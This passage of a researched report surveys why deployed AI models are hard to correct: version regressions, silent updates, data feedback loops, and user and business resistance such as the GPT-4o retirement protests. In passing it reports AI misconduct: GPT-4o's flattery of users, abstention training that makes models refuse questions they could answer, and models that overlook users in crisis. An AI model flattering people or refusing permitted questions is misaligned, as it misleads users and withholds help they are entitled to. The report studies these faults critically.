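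| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

Every upgrade made performance on some questions reliably worse, even when it raised the average. Chance is unlikely to explain this, because the method detected no reliable changes when the researchers randomly shuffled the answers between versions.

Almost all of GPT-5.6 Sol's decline in following instructions came from formatting. When the researchers ignored small differences in format, the decline shrank from 3.9 points to 0.04. A person reading the answers might not notice these differences, but they would break a program that expects an exact format.

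These percentages are probably higher than they would be in everyday use, because Xu and Wu excluded tests that the models nearly always passed or nearly always failed. They also studied only one company's models.

*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) examined five updates of smaller models with published weights. It divided negative flips by the number of cases the old version got right, instead of by all cases, which gives a higher figure (30 in 900, or 3.3%, in the worked example above). Depending on the model and the test, the new version lost between 2.6% and 55.2% of the old version's correct answers. The highest figure came from an update of a model made by the French company Mistral. The new version failed 248 of the 449 mathematics problems that the old version had solved, even though its overall accuracy rose by 1.8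 points.

Regressions can also reach products built on a model. Users often give a general model a little extra training for one task, such as summarising conversations. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) found that when the general model changed, the specialised versions got some answers wrong that they had previously got right, even though the extra training was the same.

Narrower changes have side effects too. OpenAI partly blames GPT-4o's flattery on a reward based on users' ratings. Teaching a model to decline questions it can't answer can stop it from inventing answers, but it may then also decline questions it used to answer correctly. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) proposes a way to limit this damage in models that work with images as well as text. The method leaves the answering model unchanged and adds a veto, whose strictness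 depends on how many correct answers it would block, so the only new mistake it can introduce is an unnecessary refusal.

### Silent updates

Many firms use a language model that runs on the provider's computers. The provider can retrain the model, compress it to save money or rewrite its hidden instructions. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists all three among the changes that a model in use can undergo. The customer's software stays the same, so its staff may first look in the wrong place for any fault this causes. According to *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, such faults go undetected until users complain.

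*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites Anthropic's 2025 account of three bugs that degraded its model Claude Sonnet 4. One sent up to 16% of requests to the wrong place, and another inserted stray characters into the output. The model name and connection that customers used had not changed.

An often-repeated finding about GPT-4 is that the share of its generated code that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023. Chishti and colleagues write that this happened without any version change, but Xu and Wu say the original study compared two dated versions. The finding is therefore good evidence that versions can differ a lot, but weaker evidence that a provider secretly changed one of them.

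In a small test, Chishti and colleagues gave 25 programming tasks to several Claude models, running each task three to five times. Some models changed the format of their output in ways that would break a program expecting the old one. Claude Sonnet 4 also wrote a database function that passed every check one day and failed one of them the next day. The researchers suspected an unannounced change, but with so few runs the difference could easily have been random variation.

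### Regression suites

A regression suite is a set of test cases that a team runs on every new version before adopting it. Chishti and colleagues suggest that deployers group the cases by risk and set a limit for each group. For a coding assistant, a deployer might require that more than 95% of database programs pass their tests, that every output has the right format and that none breaks a security rule. The deployer must hold any update that misses a limit until a person has reviewed it.

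*RADE* (2026) recommends running both a permanent set of cases and a fresh one, and counting how often two versions of a system choose a different type of response, such as answering, declining or referring the case to a person. This count shows changes in policy but misses changes in the content of answers. The team still has to mark the answers, because a case where the old version answered correctly and the new one answers wrongly isn't counted as a difference.

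Thorough testing takes a lot of work. Xu and Wu collected 135,000 responses to compare three models on 900 questions. With only one response per question, their statistical test would have detected none of the 457 reliable changes they found. Limits are also hard to set, since strict ones delay good updates with false alarms and loose ones let regressions through. A test suite protects only the uses someone thought to include, so it does little for undeclared consumers.

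Testing a corrective update also prolongs the harm if the faulty system stays in use meanwhile. The insurer's system made 200 wrong decisions a day, so another week of testing would mean 1,400 more. Waiting may still be worthwhile if the repair could introduce a worse fault. Alternatively, the insurer could have staff handle the claims until the tests are complete.

### Training that penalises negative flips

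Training normally reduces a loss, a number that grows as the model's answers get worse. Bansal and colleagues add a penalty for new errors:

*new loss = L + λ × D*

Here *L* is the ordinary loss, and *D* is the same loss counted only on cases that the old version got right. The developer chooses *λ*. If *λ* is 1, errors on those cases count double, so the new model is trained more strongly to avoid them. In the experiments, developers could preserve more of the old successes with little drop in accuracy up to a point, but preserving still more made the new model noticeably less accurate.

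For language models, Echterhoff and colleagues train a small set of additional weights. Training moves the adjusted model's predictions towards the new model's when it gets the next word or part of a word right, and towards the old model's when it gets it wrong. This cut negative flips by up to 40% when Meta's Llama 2 replaced Llama 1, so most of the flips remained even in the best case.

These methods depend on the developer knowing which old answers were right. Epic repaired its sepsis model partly by redefining when sepsis begins. If Epic had penalised the model for every departure from answers that were correct under the old definition, the penalty would have worked against the repair.

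Another option is to keep the old model running and send it the requests that the new one is likely to get wrong. Sheng and Lu tried this with 10% of requests in three cases, and accuracy clearly improved in only one, by 1.8 points. The deployer also has to pay for two models, and the old one still makes its old mistakes.

### Fixed dated versions

Providers typically let customers choose a fixed version of a model, often identified by its date, so they can test a new version before deciding when to switch. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) notes that software developers, researchers and regulators rely on these versions staying the same, but outsiders rarely check that they do. Its method can detect one small step of further training from the probabilities a model assigns to each piece of text, but many providers do not release those probabilities. Even when the weights stay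 fixed, there can be bugs in the systems that run the model, as there were at Anthropic.

Staying on one version of a model only postpones the switch to a newer one. Providers retire old models on published schedules, as Xu and Wu point out, and customers must then switch or lose access. A customer who has skipped several versions has to deal with all their changes at once.

The more serious drawback of staying on one version is that its faults remain. Suppose the insurer's developer releases a repaired model, but the insurer keeps using the old one for another 90 days to avoid disruption. If the old model makes 200 wrong decisions a day, it will make 18,000 more in that time.

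Developers can reduce this burden by repairing the old version without adding the new model's other changes, so that customers don't have to test a whole new model. However, developers would then have to retrain and test every version they still support. Those versions have different weights, so a repair that works in one may cause a regression in another.

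## How can a system spoil the data needed to correct it?

Engineers need examples with known outcomes to test or retrain a system, but once the system is in use, its outputs can change the outcomes they later record. This feedback loop can make a working system look faulty or a harmful one look accurate.

### A repair that undoes a success

Suppose that 1,000 patients a year arrive at a hospital with the same symptoms, and that 30% of them would die under ordinary care.

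1. The hospital installs a model trained on its past records. The model puts these patients' risk at 30% and sends an alert for any patient above 20%.
2. Doctors respond to the alerts with a treatment that halves the risk, so 150 patients die instead of 300.
3. The year's records now show a death rate of 15% for these symptoms.
4. Engineers retrain the model on those records, and it scores such patients at 15%, below the alert threshold.
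5. The alerts stop, doctors stop giving the treatment, and deaths return to 300.

The engineers programmed the retrained model correctly, and it correctly estimates the risk of patients who get the treatment, but the hospital uses that estimate to decide who needs treatment. If the engineers retrain again on only the latest year's data, the estimated risk goes back to 30% and the alerts return, so the hospital alternates between 150 and 300 deaths. The effect would be weaker in real hospitals, because doctors treat some patients without any alert.

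Keeping the older records helps for a while. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) reports research in which retraining on the full history held up better than updating on recent data only. In the example, one year without the alert and one year with it average 22.5%, so the alerts continue. After three years with the alert, the average over all four years is 18.75%, and the alerts stop.

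Vaid and colleagues simulated this kind of loop in a 2023 paper in *Annals of Internal Medicine*. Using data from 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston, they had simulated doctors act on models that predicted death or acute kidney injury. They varied how often the doctors followed the advice and how well the treatment worked. Each model's threshold was low enough to catch 90% of the patients who would have the predicted outcome. One of the main measures was specificity, the share of the other patients who got no alert.

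After a single retraining, the specificity of the model that predicts deaths fell by between 9% and 39%. It fell by between 8% and 15% when the researchers built that model after a kidney model was in use. By using one model, a hospital can therefore spoil the data for another it hasn't bought yet. When both models ran at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by between 1% and 28%. Vaid calls this a "model-eat-model world" in Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*

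The patients were real, but the doctors' responses were simulated, and hospitals rarely know in advance how closely doctors will follow a model. Later clinical papers mostly add simulations and constructed examples, so the size of the effect on real wards remains uncertain. But the problem does come up in practice. When developers in Scotland built the fourth version of a model that predicts emergency hospital admissions, family doctors could already see the third version's scores and might have acted on them. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* lists this among the practical difficulties of the new version.

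### Why accuracy can mislead

The loop also affects monitoring, even if nobody retrains the model. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated doctors who prevented some of the bad outcomes that a model predicted. The model stayed the same, but its measured accuracy fell as treatment became more common and more effective. In another simulation, the treatment rate rose by 16 percentage points. The measured share of bad outcomes that the model caught was then about 40% below its true value, and the measured share of alerts that were correct was about 65% below its true value. A hospital that trusted these figures might retrain or withdraw a model that was saving lives.

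The opposite mistake is worse. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer dying cancer patients because of its side effects. The hospital treats only the patients who, according to a model, will live at least six months. The model predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours won't live that long, so they get no radiotherapy. But these tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn it from the patients it would have helped.

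Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the patients have fast-growing tumours. When everyone gets radiotherapy, 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours survive six months, compared with 60% of those with slow-growing ones. Without radiotherapy, survival falls to 20% for fast-growing tumours and stays at 60% for slow-growing ones. The new policy therefore causes 20 more deaths within six months for every 100 patients with fast-growing tumours. Yet the model ranks patients better than before, because the two groups' survival rates now differ more. The chance that it scored a random survivor above a random patient who died rises from 60% to 71%, counting ties as half.

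A better ranking can also be a good sign. Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out what a change in ranking means in a simple setting, where the model divides patients into two groups and the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one.

| Who gets treatment now | Who got it before | If the ranking improves, the policy was | If the ranking worsens, the policy was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good outlook | Everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
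| Patients with a good outlook | No one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients at high risk | Everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients at high risk | No one | Harmful | Beneficial |

Checking whether the predicted risks are right on average doesn't solve the problem. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model's predicted risks match outcomes both before and after a hospital starts using it, then treatment decisions either did not change or changed only where treatment makes no difference. They argue that hospitals should monitor treatment decisions and patients' outcomes as well as predictions. Their results come from mathematics and a numerical experiment, with no patient data, and real hospitals seldom treat everyone or no one. But even in this simple setting, high accuracy is not always good.

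Retraining can then make such a harm permanent. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example involving ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to a patient's blood outside the body. A model gives patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant a 9% chance of survival, and the hospital offers ECMO only to patients with at least a 10% chance. These patients go without it and die, and the retrained model puts their chance at 0%. If ECMO later improves enough to save such patients, the hospital's records won't show it, because nobody in the group receives it.

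### Does repeated retraining settle down?

In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues study these loops mathematically. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. Each version of a model produces its own data, and each retraining finds the version that best fits the data produced by the previous version. They call a version stable if it is already the best fit for the data it produces, so that retraining doesn't change it.

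Whether retraining reaches a stable version depends on three quantities:

- Sensitivity, *ε*, limits how far the data can move when the model changes by a given amount. If doctors ignore the model, it is zero.
- Strong convexity, *γ*, describes how sharply the model's average error rises as its settings move away from the best ones. The error forms a bowl, and a steeply curved bowl has a lowest point that is hard to shift.
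- Smoothness, *β*, limits how quickly the slope of that bowl can change when the model or the data change. If *β* is small, slightly different data tilt the bowl only slightly.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles on a single stable version if

*ε* < *γ* / *β*

Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable version by at most *ε* × *β* / *γ*. If that number is 0.5, a distance of 8 shrinks to at most 4, then 2, then 1. If it is 1 or more, retraining may never settle. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, stresses that convergence is not guaranteed when any of the three conditions fails. Large neural networks generally lack strong convexity, so the theorem rarely applies to them.

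The hospital with the 20% threshold also falls outside the theorem, because a tiny change in its model has a large effect on the data. Moving the score from 19% to 21% changes the treatment of all 1,000 patients. Perdomo and colleagues give a similar example in which retraining jumps back and forth forever.

Predictions can stabilise and still cause harm, as a lending example adapted from their paper shows. Suppose that, left alone, 70% of group A and 30% of group B would repay a loan. The bank charges more where it expects less repayment, and the higher price causes more defaults. For every point the bank's prediction is above or below 50%, the true repayment rate moves a fifth of a point in the same direction from its original level. The bank first predicts 70% and 30%, and the actual rates are 74% and 26%. It retrains on these results and gets 74.8% and 25.2%, and the figures soon settle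 at 75% and 25%. The predictions are now exactly right, but five of every 100 borrowers in group B default because of them.

Perdomo and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, every stable version is close to the version with the lowest error on the data it produces itself, and that the two get closer as sensitivity falls. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs cases where sensitivity is higher, though still low enough for retraining to settle, and retraining settles on the version with the highest such error. Error here also counts only wrong predictions, so the ECMO model that predicts 0% survival has zero error when all the patients die.

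Researchers have recently looked for ways to reach stability under weaker conditions. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) describes a result by Farina and Perdomo that if a developer updates a series of models by a suitable method, choosing among them at random is approximately stable, however the data change in response. This is useful when constant retraining is the problem, but it doesn't help a hospital whose stable model is harmful.

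### Patrols that confirm their own predictions

When a hospital model predicts that a patient will die, treatment can prevent the death that would have shown the model was right. Software that predicts where crime will happen can go wrong because police officers record more crime in the places they visit.

Suppose two districts have equal crime, but by chance the police have recorded 60 incidents in one and 40 in the other. Forecasting software sends patrols to the district with more records, and only patrols add records. After officers find 100 more incidents, the totals are 160 and 40. Anyone who checks the forecasts against the records will find strong support for them, and retraining the software on those records will make its forecasts more lopsided.

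In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and Neville (2017) use a mathematical model to prove that predictive policing software can keep sending police back to the same areas whatever the true crime rate. Crimes reported by residents enter the records without a patrol, which weakens this feedback loop but does not remove it. The researchers propose changing which incidents go into the software so that it can learn the true rates without changing its internal workings.

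*Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019) cites a finding by Kristian Lum and William Isaac that the software PredPol marked predominantly Black neighbourhoods as hotspots. Arrests there could then become training data and lead to still more policing. These studies explain how the software can amplify an existing bias, but don't measure how much it has done so in any city today.

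### Models trained on other models' output

Generative models, which produce text or images, can spoil data by adding to it. People publish the output online, developers collect it, and some of it ends up in the training data for later models. Repeatedly training models on the output of earlier ones can cause model collapse, a gradual loss of quality and variety.

When models are trained on other models' output, rare things tend to disappear first. Suppose a dialect phrase occurs in one of every 1,000 sentences, and a model reproduces this rate perfectly. If it generates 1,000 sentences, there is a 37% chance that none contains the phrase. In that case, a new model trained only on those sentences can't learn the phrase, and neither can later models trained only on the new model's output.

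Shumailov and colleagues introduced the term "model collapse" in 2023 and published their result in *Nature* in 2024. According to *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024), they found that models eventually and inevitably degrade when developers train each new one only on synthetic data (data generated by a model).

The main reply is that developers can keep the original data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) concludes that collapse does not occur if developers add synthetic data to the real data instead of replacing it. This holds even as the real share of the total shrinks, to a tenth by the tenth generation if each generation adds as much data as the original set contained. Developers also don't have to know which items are real.

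*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) seems to contradict this, since it finds that collapse generally persists in mixed data unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero, and that collapse can be worse in larger models. But the paper compares a mixed set with an equally large set of purely real data. Synthetic data can be a poor substitute for real data without errors growing from one generation to the next. The position paper *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) adds that some researchers have misread a condition that is sufficient to prevent collapse as a necessary one.

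As of 2026, replacing all real data with synthetic data still looks dangerous. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that, for data that follow a bell curve, the minimum expected distance from the real data at first grows with the square of the number of generations. It also finds that keeping even 1% real data changes the outcome qualitatively. It is less clear how much real data a large model needs to perform well. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) derives the best weights for new real data and synthetic data in simpler models, along with a minimum weight on real data that prevents collapse.

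Repairing or replacing a faulty model doesn't remove the answers it has already written. Thousands of faulty answers may remain online, and a later model may learn the same fault from them.

### Remedies and what they cost

The easiest safeguard is for the hospital to log which patients triggered an alert, which were treated, and which version of the model was running. With these records and a good estimate of how well the treatment works, Ansari and colleagues can calculate what would have happened without the model. Suppose doctors treat 600 of the 1,000 patients because of the alert, and 210 die. If the treatment lowers each treated patient's risk by 15 percentage points, treating 60% of patients lowered the overall death rate by 9 points. Adding those 9 points to the observed 21% gives the original 30%.

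In their simulations, this method closely recovered the model's true performance. However, it needs an accurate estimate of the treatment's effect, and researchers can't fully check whether some unrecorded difference between treated and untreated patients has distorted that estimate. Adding "received treatment" as a model input can make the problem worse, because doctors tend to treat the sickest patients and the model may learn that treatment is a sign of higher risk.

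The hospital also can't simply study the patients who got a score but no treatment. These patients often went untreated because they seemed likely to recover, so they differ from the rest. *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) warns that such a group isn't an adequate substitute for one chosen in advance, even when the hospital has recorded every treatment.

Tracking provenance means recording where each piece of data came from and which systems could have influenced it. This lets a developer keep a set of records from before a system's release, or give more weight to text that people wrote. It requires storage and administration, and old records become less useful as medicine and language change. Much online text also has no reliable label showing its origin. Where true outcomes are missing, some organisations generate substitute outcome labels automatically, for example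 from radiologists' reports. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) notes that these labels can be wrong too, so someone has to check the process that produces them.

A hold-out group gives the most direct evidence of the untreated risk. The hospital randomly selects some patients whose doctors never see the model's score, and engineers track their outcomes. But in the example, withholding the alert means withholding a treatment that halves deaths. If the hospital holds out 50 of the 1,000 patients, it can expect 7 or 8 extra deaths, and the estimated risk will typically fall between 17% and 43%. This range includes the 20% threshold, so the engineers might still switch the alerts off. Holding out 200 patients narrows the range to between 24% and 36% but causes about 30 extra deaths. The spoiled update would cause 150 a year, but a patient who was denied the alert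 won't accept that as a justification.

Ansari and colleagues raise this objection, especially once doctors rely on a tool as part of normal care. *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* replies that without such a group everyone may end up with worse scores, and that hospitals should at least consider one. It accepts that some settings can't leave even one person without a score, and that hospitals there have to use a less accurate model. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) examines the choice in terms of doing good, avoiding harm, respecting patients' autonomy and treating them fairly.

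The case for a hold-out group is strongest when nobody knows whether acting on the score helps. The hospital in the example already knows that the treatment halves deaths, so it should first try to correct the records by calculation. For a new tool whose benefit is uncertain, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial that randomly gives the model to some caregivers and not to others, then compares their patients' outcomes. Balcarcel and colleagues also favour such trials but warn that they can take years, by which time patients and treatments may have changed enough that the model needs retraining and another trial.

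## Why do users and businesses resist corrections?

Even when a developer has a working fix for a fault, people who rely on the faulty version may not want it changed. Some have arranged their work around it, and others have grown fond of it. The developer may also lose money by changing it. The best-documented case is OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o, after the company had rolled back an update in April 2025 that made the model flatter users.

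### The removal of GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, by Wu's count. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most users. Within hours, people were protesting on X, many under the hashtag #keep4o. OpenAI brought the model back within days, but only for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026).

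OpenAI (2026) later explained that it had changed its mind because some subscribers said they needed more time to move tasks such as creative brainstorming to a new model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. On 29 January 2026, the company announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that newer models now had better personalities that users could adjust, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. It also said that retiring GPT-4o would let it concentrate on the models most people use.

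The 0.1% figure may understate GPT-4o's popularity, because only subscribers could choose it. It could also represent many people, since 0.1% of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in spring 2025 would be 500,000.

OpenAI had also given a safety reason for the change. In an August 2025 statement that Wu quotes, it listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. The January announcement did not mention this. So the replacement was mainly a capability update but partly a correction, and people who opposed it may not have objected to the corrective part.

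A narrower change that autumn was more clearly a correction. In September 2025 OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to a different model when a conversation turned to sensitive or emotional topics, even if the user had chosen GPT-4o. Users kept GPT-4o for everything else, but many objected to the switching too.

### What the protesters wrote

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, collected the 1,482 English posts on X, from 381 accounts, that used the hashtag from 6 to 14 August 2025. Two researchers sorted all the posts using ten categories, but more than half fitted none of them. About 13% showed dependence on GPT-4o for work and similar tasks, about 27% showed emotional attachment to it, and some showed both. The line between dependence and attachment is also unclear, because Lai's codebook lists one-sided emotional bonds under dependence while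 her results describe them as attachment.

Many people who depended on GPT-4o for work had spent a long time learning how to phrase requests for it. One user who ran a creative business called its sudden loss a huge blow. Others had given the chatbot a name and confided in it. One wrote of a companion called Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

Lai also examined why private disappointment became a public campaign. She used lists of words and phrases to find posts about losing a choice and posts about users' rights. Of the posts that mentioned a lost choice, 28% also made a claim about rights, compared with 15% of the others. Among the 31 posts with the strongest wording, such as "forced" or "imposed", the share was 52%. Expressions of grief and betrayal were not clearly more common in posts about lost choice. Lai concludes that people protested partly because OpenAI had given them no option.

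This is plausible, since psychologists have long found that people resist restrictions more when someone openly imposes them. However, 52% of 31 posts is only 16, and a few people could have written many of them, since the ten most active accounts wrote 28% of the whole collection. The study also shows only that certain words appear together. Someone already angry may well write both "forced" and "rights" even if neither idea caused the anger.

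Wu's study covers a longer period, from August 2025 to March 2026, and 61,846 original posts from 6,270 accounts in 38 languages. Posting peaked around GPT-4o's final retirement in February. About 40% of the posts clear enough to analyse gave a reason for keeping the model. Of these, 37% mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship, 31% the model's style or the quality of its answers, 29% users' rights, and 28% the lack of an equivalent replacement. A post could count towards two reasons.

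Nearly half of the posts clear enough to analyse made at least one demand:

| Demand | Share of posts with a demand |
|---|---|
| OpenAI should explain its decisions and answer for them | 46% |
| Restore or keep GPT-4o | 42% |
| Stop or reverse changes to the model's behaviour | 21% |
| Give users control over which model they use | 20% |
| Stop portraying GPT-4o's users as addicted or deluded | 13% |
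| Give fair notice and an adequate replacement | 12% |
| Preserve the model for the long term or release it | 4% |
| Compensate users | 1% |

The third row comes closest to measuring resistance to correction. Its 5,746 posts include objections to safety mechanisms and to switching models in emotional conversations, but also complaints about other changes to the system, so we can't tell how many people opposed a safety measure. In 39% of these posts, people also argued that the alternatives weren't good enough.

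These percentages are provisional. GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the disputed model, sorted the posts. Wu checked the reasons on a sample of 200 posts by comparing one person's labels with the majority choice of five language models. The labels overlapped by about 72% on average. Nobody has yet checked the demands this way.

*The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) compared 74 Japanese and 76 English posts from the first 48 hours, over 90% of them from X. Attachment appeared in 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones. Naito attributes the difference to culture, arguing that Japanese users more readily described the change as the loss of a relationship, while English speakers responded with protest, irony and jokes. Different kinds of people may also use X in the two languages, and the study can't separate that effect from culture.

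Naito also argues that attachment makes people less willing to accept updates, which shortens the period in which a developer can change a model without a backlash. The study did not measure this. Naito found the posts by searching for reactions to GPT-4o's removal, so people who switched to GPT-5 without comment were unlikely to appear, and nobody asked those who did post what change they would have accepted. Estimates of attachment also vary widely between researchers. Lai found it in 27% of English posts from the same week, compared with Naito's 38%.

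### Had the newer models lost their empathy?

Many protesters said that GPT-4o's successors were cold. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested this claim on GPT-4o and two newer models, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. A clinical psychologist wrote 14 conversations in which a user talks about problems such as grief, loneliness or suicidal thoughts. Each model went through each conversation five times, producing 2,100 replies in total. A language model scored every reply from 1 to 10 on six qualities.

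| Quality | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy are small enough to be chance. The newer models were better at recognising that someone was in danger but more inclined to give advice best left to a professional. In one conversation, a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm is in acute distress. GPT-4o averaged 3.6 for recognising the crisis in its second and third replies, while GPT-5-mini's average never fell below 7.8. But in a conversation about panic attacks, GPT-4o scored higher than GPT-5-mini for avoiding unsafe advice, with 9.68 against 7.64.

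If these scores are right, the newer models fixed a serious fault but got worse in another way. Users would have had trouble noticing either change. A teenager whose distress the chatbot overlooks may find it pleasantly calm, and she is unlikely to campaign for a model that would have responded to her distress. The people a correction would help most may therefore be absent from the public debate about it.

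The test can't show whether the protesters were wrong about warmth. It used GPT-5-mini, a smaller model than the GPT-5 that replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and its scripted conversations lacked the months of shared history that many users valued. The median empathy score was 9 out of 10 for all three models, which left little room to show a difference at the top of the scale. Keeman and Keeman used a scoring system from a company that one of them founded and had no human ratings to compare it with. The protesters may have been describing a real change in tone that the empathy scale did not measure.

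Keeman and Keeman suggest that GPT-4o was less consistent, and that users remembered its best moments. That may partly explain why users wanted to keep GPT-4o, but o4-mini's empathy scores varied even more, and few people campaigned to keep it. Keeman and Keeman reply that most people never became familiar with o4-mini, because OpenAI aimed it at software developers.

### Attachment and time

Something similar had already happened with Replika, an app that people use as an artificial friend or partner. When Replika's developer removed erotic role-play in 2023, users in a case study that Lai summarises felt betrayed by the company and reacted as if their companion had died, even though the app kept running. Keeman and Keeman cite a Harvard Business School study in which about 37% of Replika users described the chatbot as a partner, so for them removing a feature meant changing someone they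 felt they knew.

When another companion app, Soulmate, shut down, some users tried to recreate their companion on a different service. Others believed their companion could exist only in Soulmate and mourned it. Lai uses this contrast to explain why GPT-4o's users protested instead of leaving. Someone who thinks of a companion as a set of memories and habits can take it elsewhere, but someone who thinks of it as GPT-4o itself has to persuade OpenAI to keep the model available. Wu's figures fit this explanation, since only about 2% of the posts were mainly about alternatives.

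If attachment grows with use, a fault that goes unnoticed for longer should also be harder to remove. There is some evidence that attachment grows this way. Wu describes a 12-week study of 25 Replika users in which relationships generally formed gradually, although people differed a lot. OpenAI's easy rollback in April 2025 and the protests in August also fit, but time was not the only difference between the two cases. In April users were complaining about the new version and got the familiar one back, while in August they lost the familiar one.

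### What a developer loses by acting

Businesses that build products on a model have more practical reasons to resist a change, the simplest being that their products can stop working. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) gives the example of a developer that limits what a model can do by reducing the amount of text it can take in at once. Any product that sends requests over the new limit then fails, even though the developer has not withdrawn the model.

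Larger corrections can cost the developer more. If it takes a model offline, it loses income until the model returns, and customers may switch to a rival permanently. They may also blame the developer when their own products break. A developer that didn't reserve the right to withdraw the model may face legal claims. Some contracts also require the developer to keep the service available for a minimum share of the time or to resolve incidents by a deadline. O'Brien and colleagues warn that such requirements can push a company to put a dangerous model back into use too soon.

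The developer's costs can differ greatly from everyone else's. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model earns its developer $1 million a day and has a fault that will take ten days to repair. Until then, the fault costs users $3 million a day beyond the $200,000 a day that the developer pays in refunds and claims. Leaving the model in use costs the developer $2 million, while withdrawing it costs $10 million plus whatever the departing customers would have paid later. If the model is worth less than $3 million a day to users after they have paid for it, they would be better off without it, but the developer saves at least $8 million by leaving it running.

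Developers have even less reason to withdraw a faulty model when a rival keeps selling a similar one. If half the users move to a rival's model with the same fault, the withdrawal prevents only half the harm, and the developer that acted responsibly loses those customers. O'Brien and colleagues call this a coordination problem and add that developers may also expect openly published models to catch up soon, which would make withdrawal pointless in the long run.

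Developers have a stronger commercial reason to release new abilities than to repair old faults. Wu cites an estimate by the analytics company Appfigures that ChatGPT's mobile revenue rose 22% on the day OpenAI announced GPT-4o. Customers rarely pay to have a fault fixed, particularly one they hadn't noticed.

People sometimes have unselfish reasons for resisting the withdrawal of a model. If an emergency service or a hospital relies on the model, sudden withdrawal can itself injure people. O'Brien and colleagues expect this problem to grow as more organisations adopt AI models and use them for more sensitive work. In time, customers and shareholders, and possibly even regulators, could push to keep a faulty model running.

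These are arguments about incentives, and O'Brien and colleagues do not measure how often such costs have delayed a correction. The retirement of GPT-4o offers a little evidence. Business and education customers could keep using it in Custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT that customers set up for particular tasks) until 3 April 2026, 49 days longer than ordinary subscribers, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. OpenAI has also planned for large organisations and schools whose work relies on older models. Its *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* offers them temporary access, so they don't need to campaign publicly for it.

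Extra time is sensible if the old model is only outdated. But Keeman and Keeman's scores suggest that it overlooks people in crisis. If it does, the students and employees who use it are exposed to that fault for seven more weeks.

### Tay and Galactica

Developers have withdrawn faulty models quickly when little depended on them. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because it was producing abusive messages. Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days because it made things up. O'Brien and colleagues point out that neither had been available long enough for many other products to rely on it. They worry that companies will be less willing to withdraw models that are more deeply built into other firms' products.

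Tay and Galactica are consistent with this worry but don't prove it. Both models failed publicly, so their developers had little to investigate and a lot to gain from ending the bad publicity. A fault that appears in one answer in a thousand would take longer to confirm, even if nobody depended on the model. Both companies could also give up a new experimental product more easily than OpenAI could give up ChatGPT.

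The number of users isn't a good measure of dependence either. Hundreds of millions of people depended on ChatGPT in April 2025, but hardly anyone yet depended on the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI rolled back.

### How much can a protest prove?

The campaign for GPT-4o shows that removing the model hurt some of its users. Whether OpenAI was right to remove it depends on how that harm compares with the harm of keeping it, which posts on X can't measure. A strong reaction might be a sign of the emotional reliance that OpenAI said it wanted to reduce, but a company could unfairly use that argument to dismiss any complaint. Some people complained about worse answers, broken routines or a change without warning, and they could be right about all of this even if GPT-4o had a serious fault.

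The posts also can't show how many users felt the same way. People used the hashtag because they wanted to keep GPT-4o, so those who preferred GPT-5 had little reason to use it. Wu's 6,270 accounts were about one for every 80,000 weekly ChatGPT users in spring 2025. Many others may have been unhappy without posting, or may not have cared.

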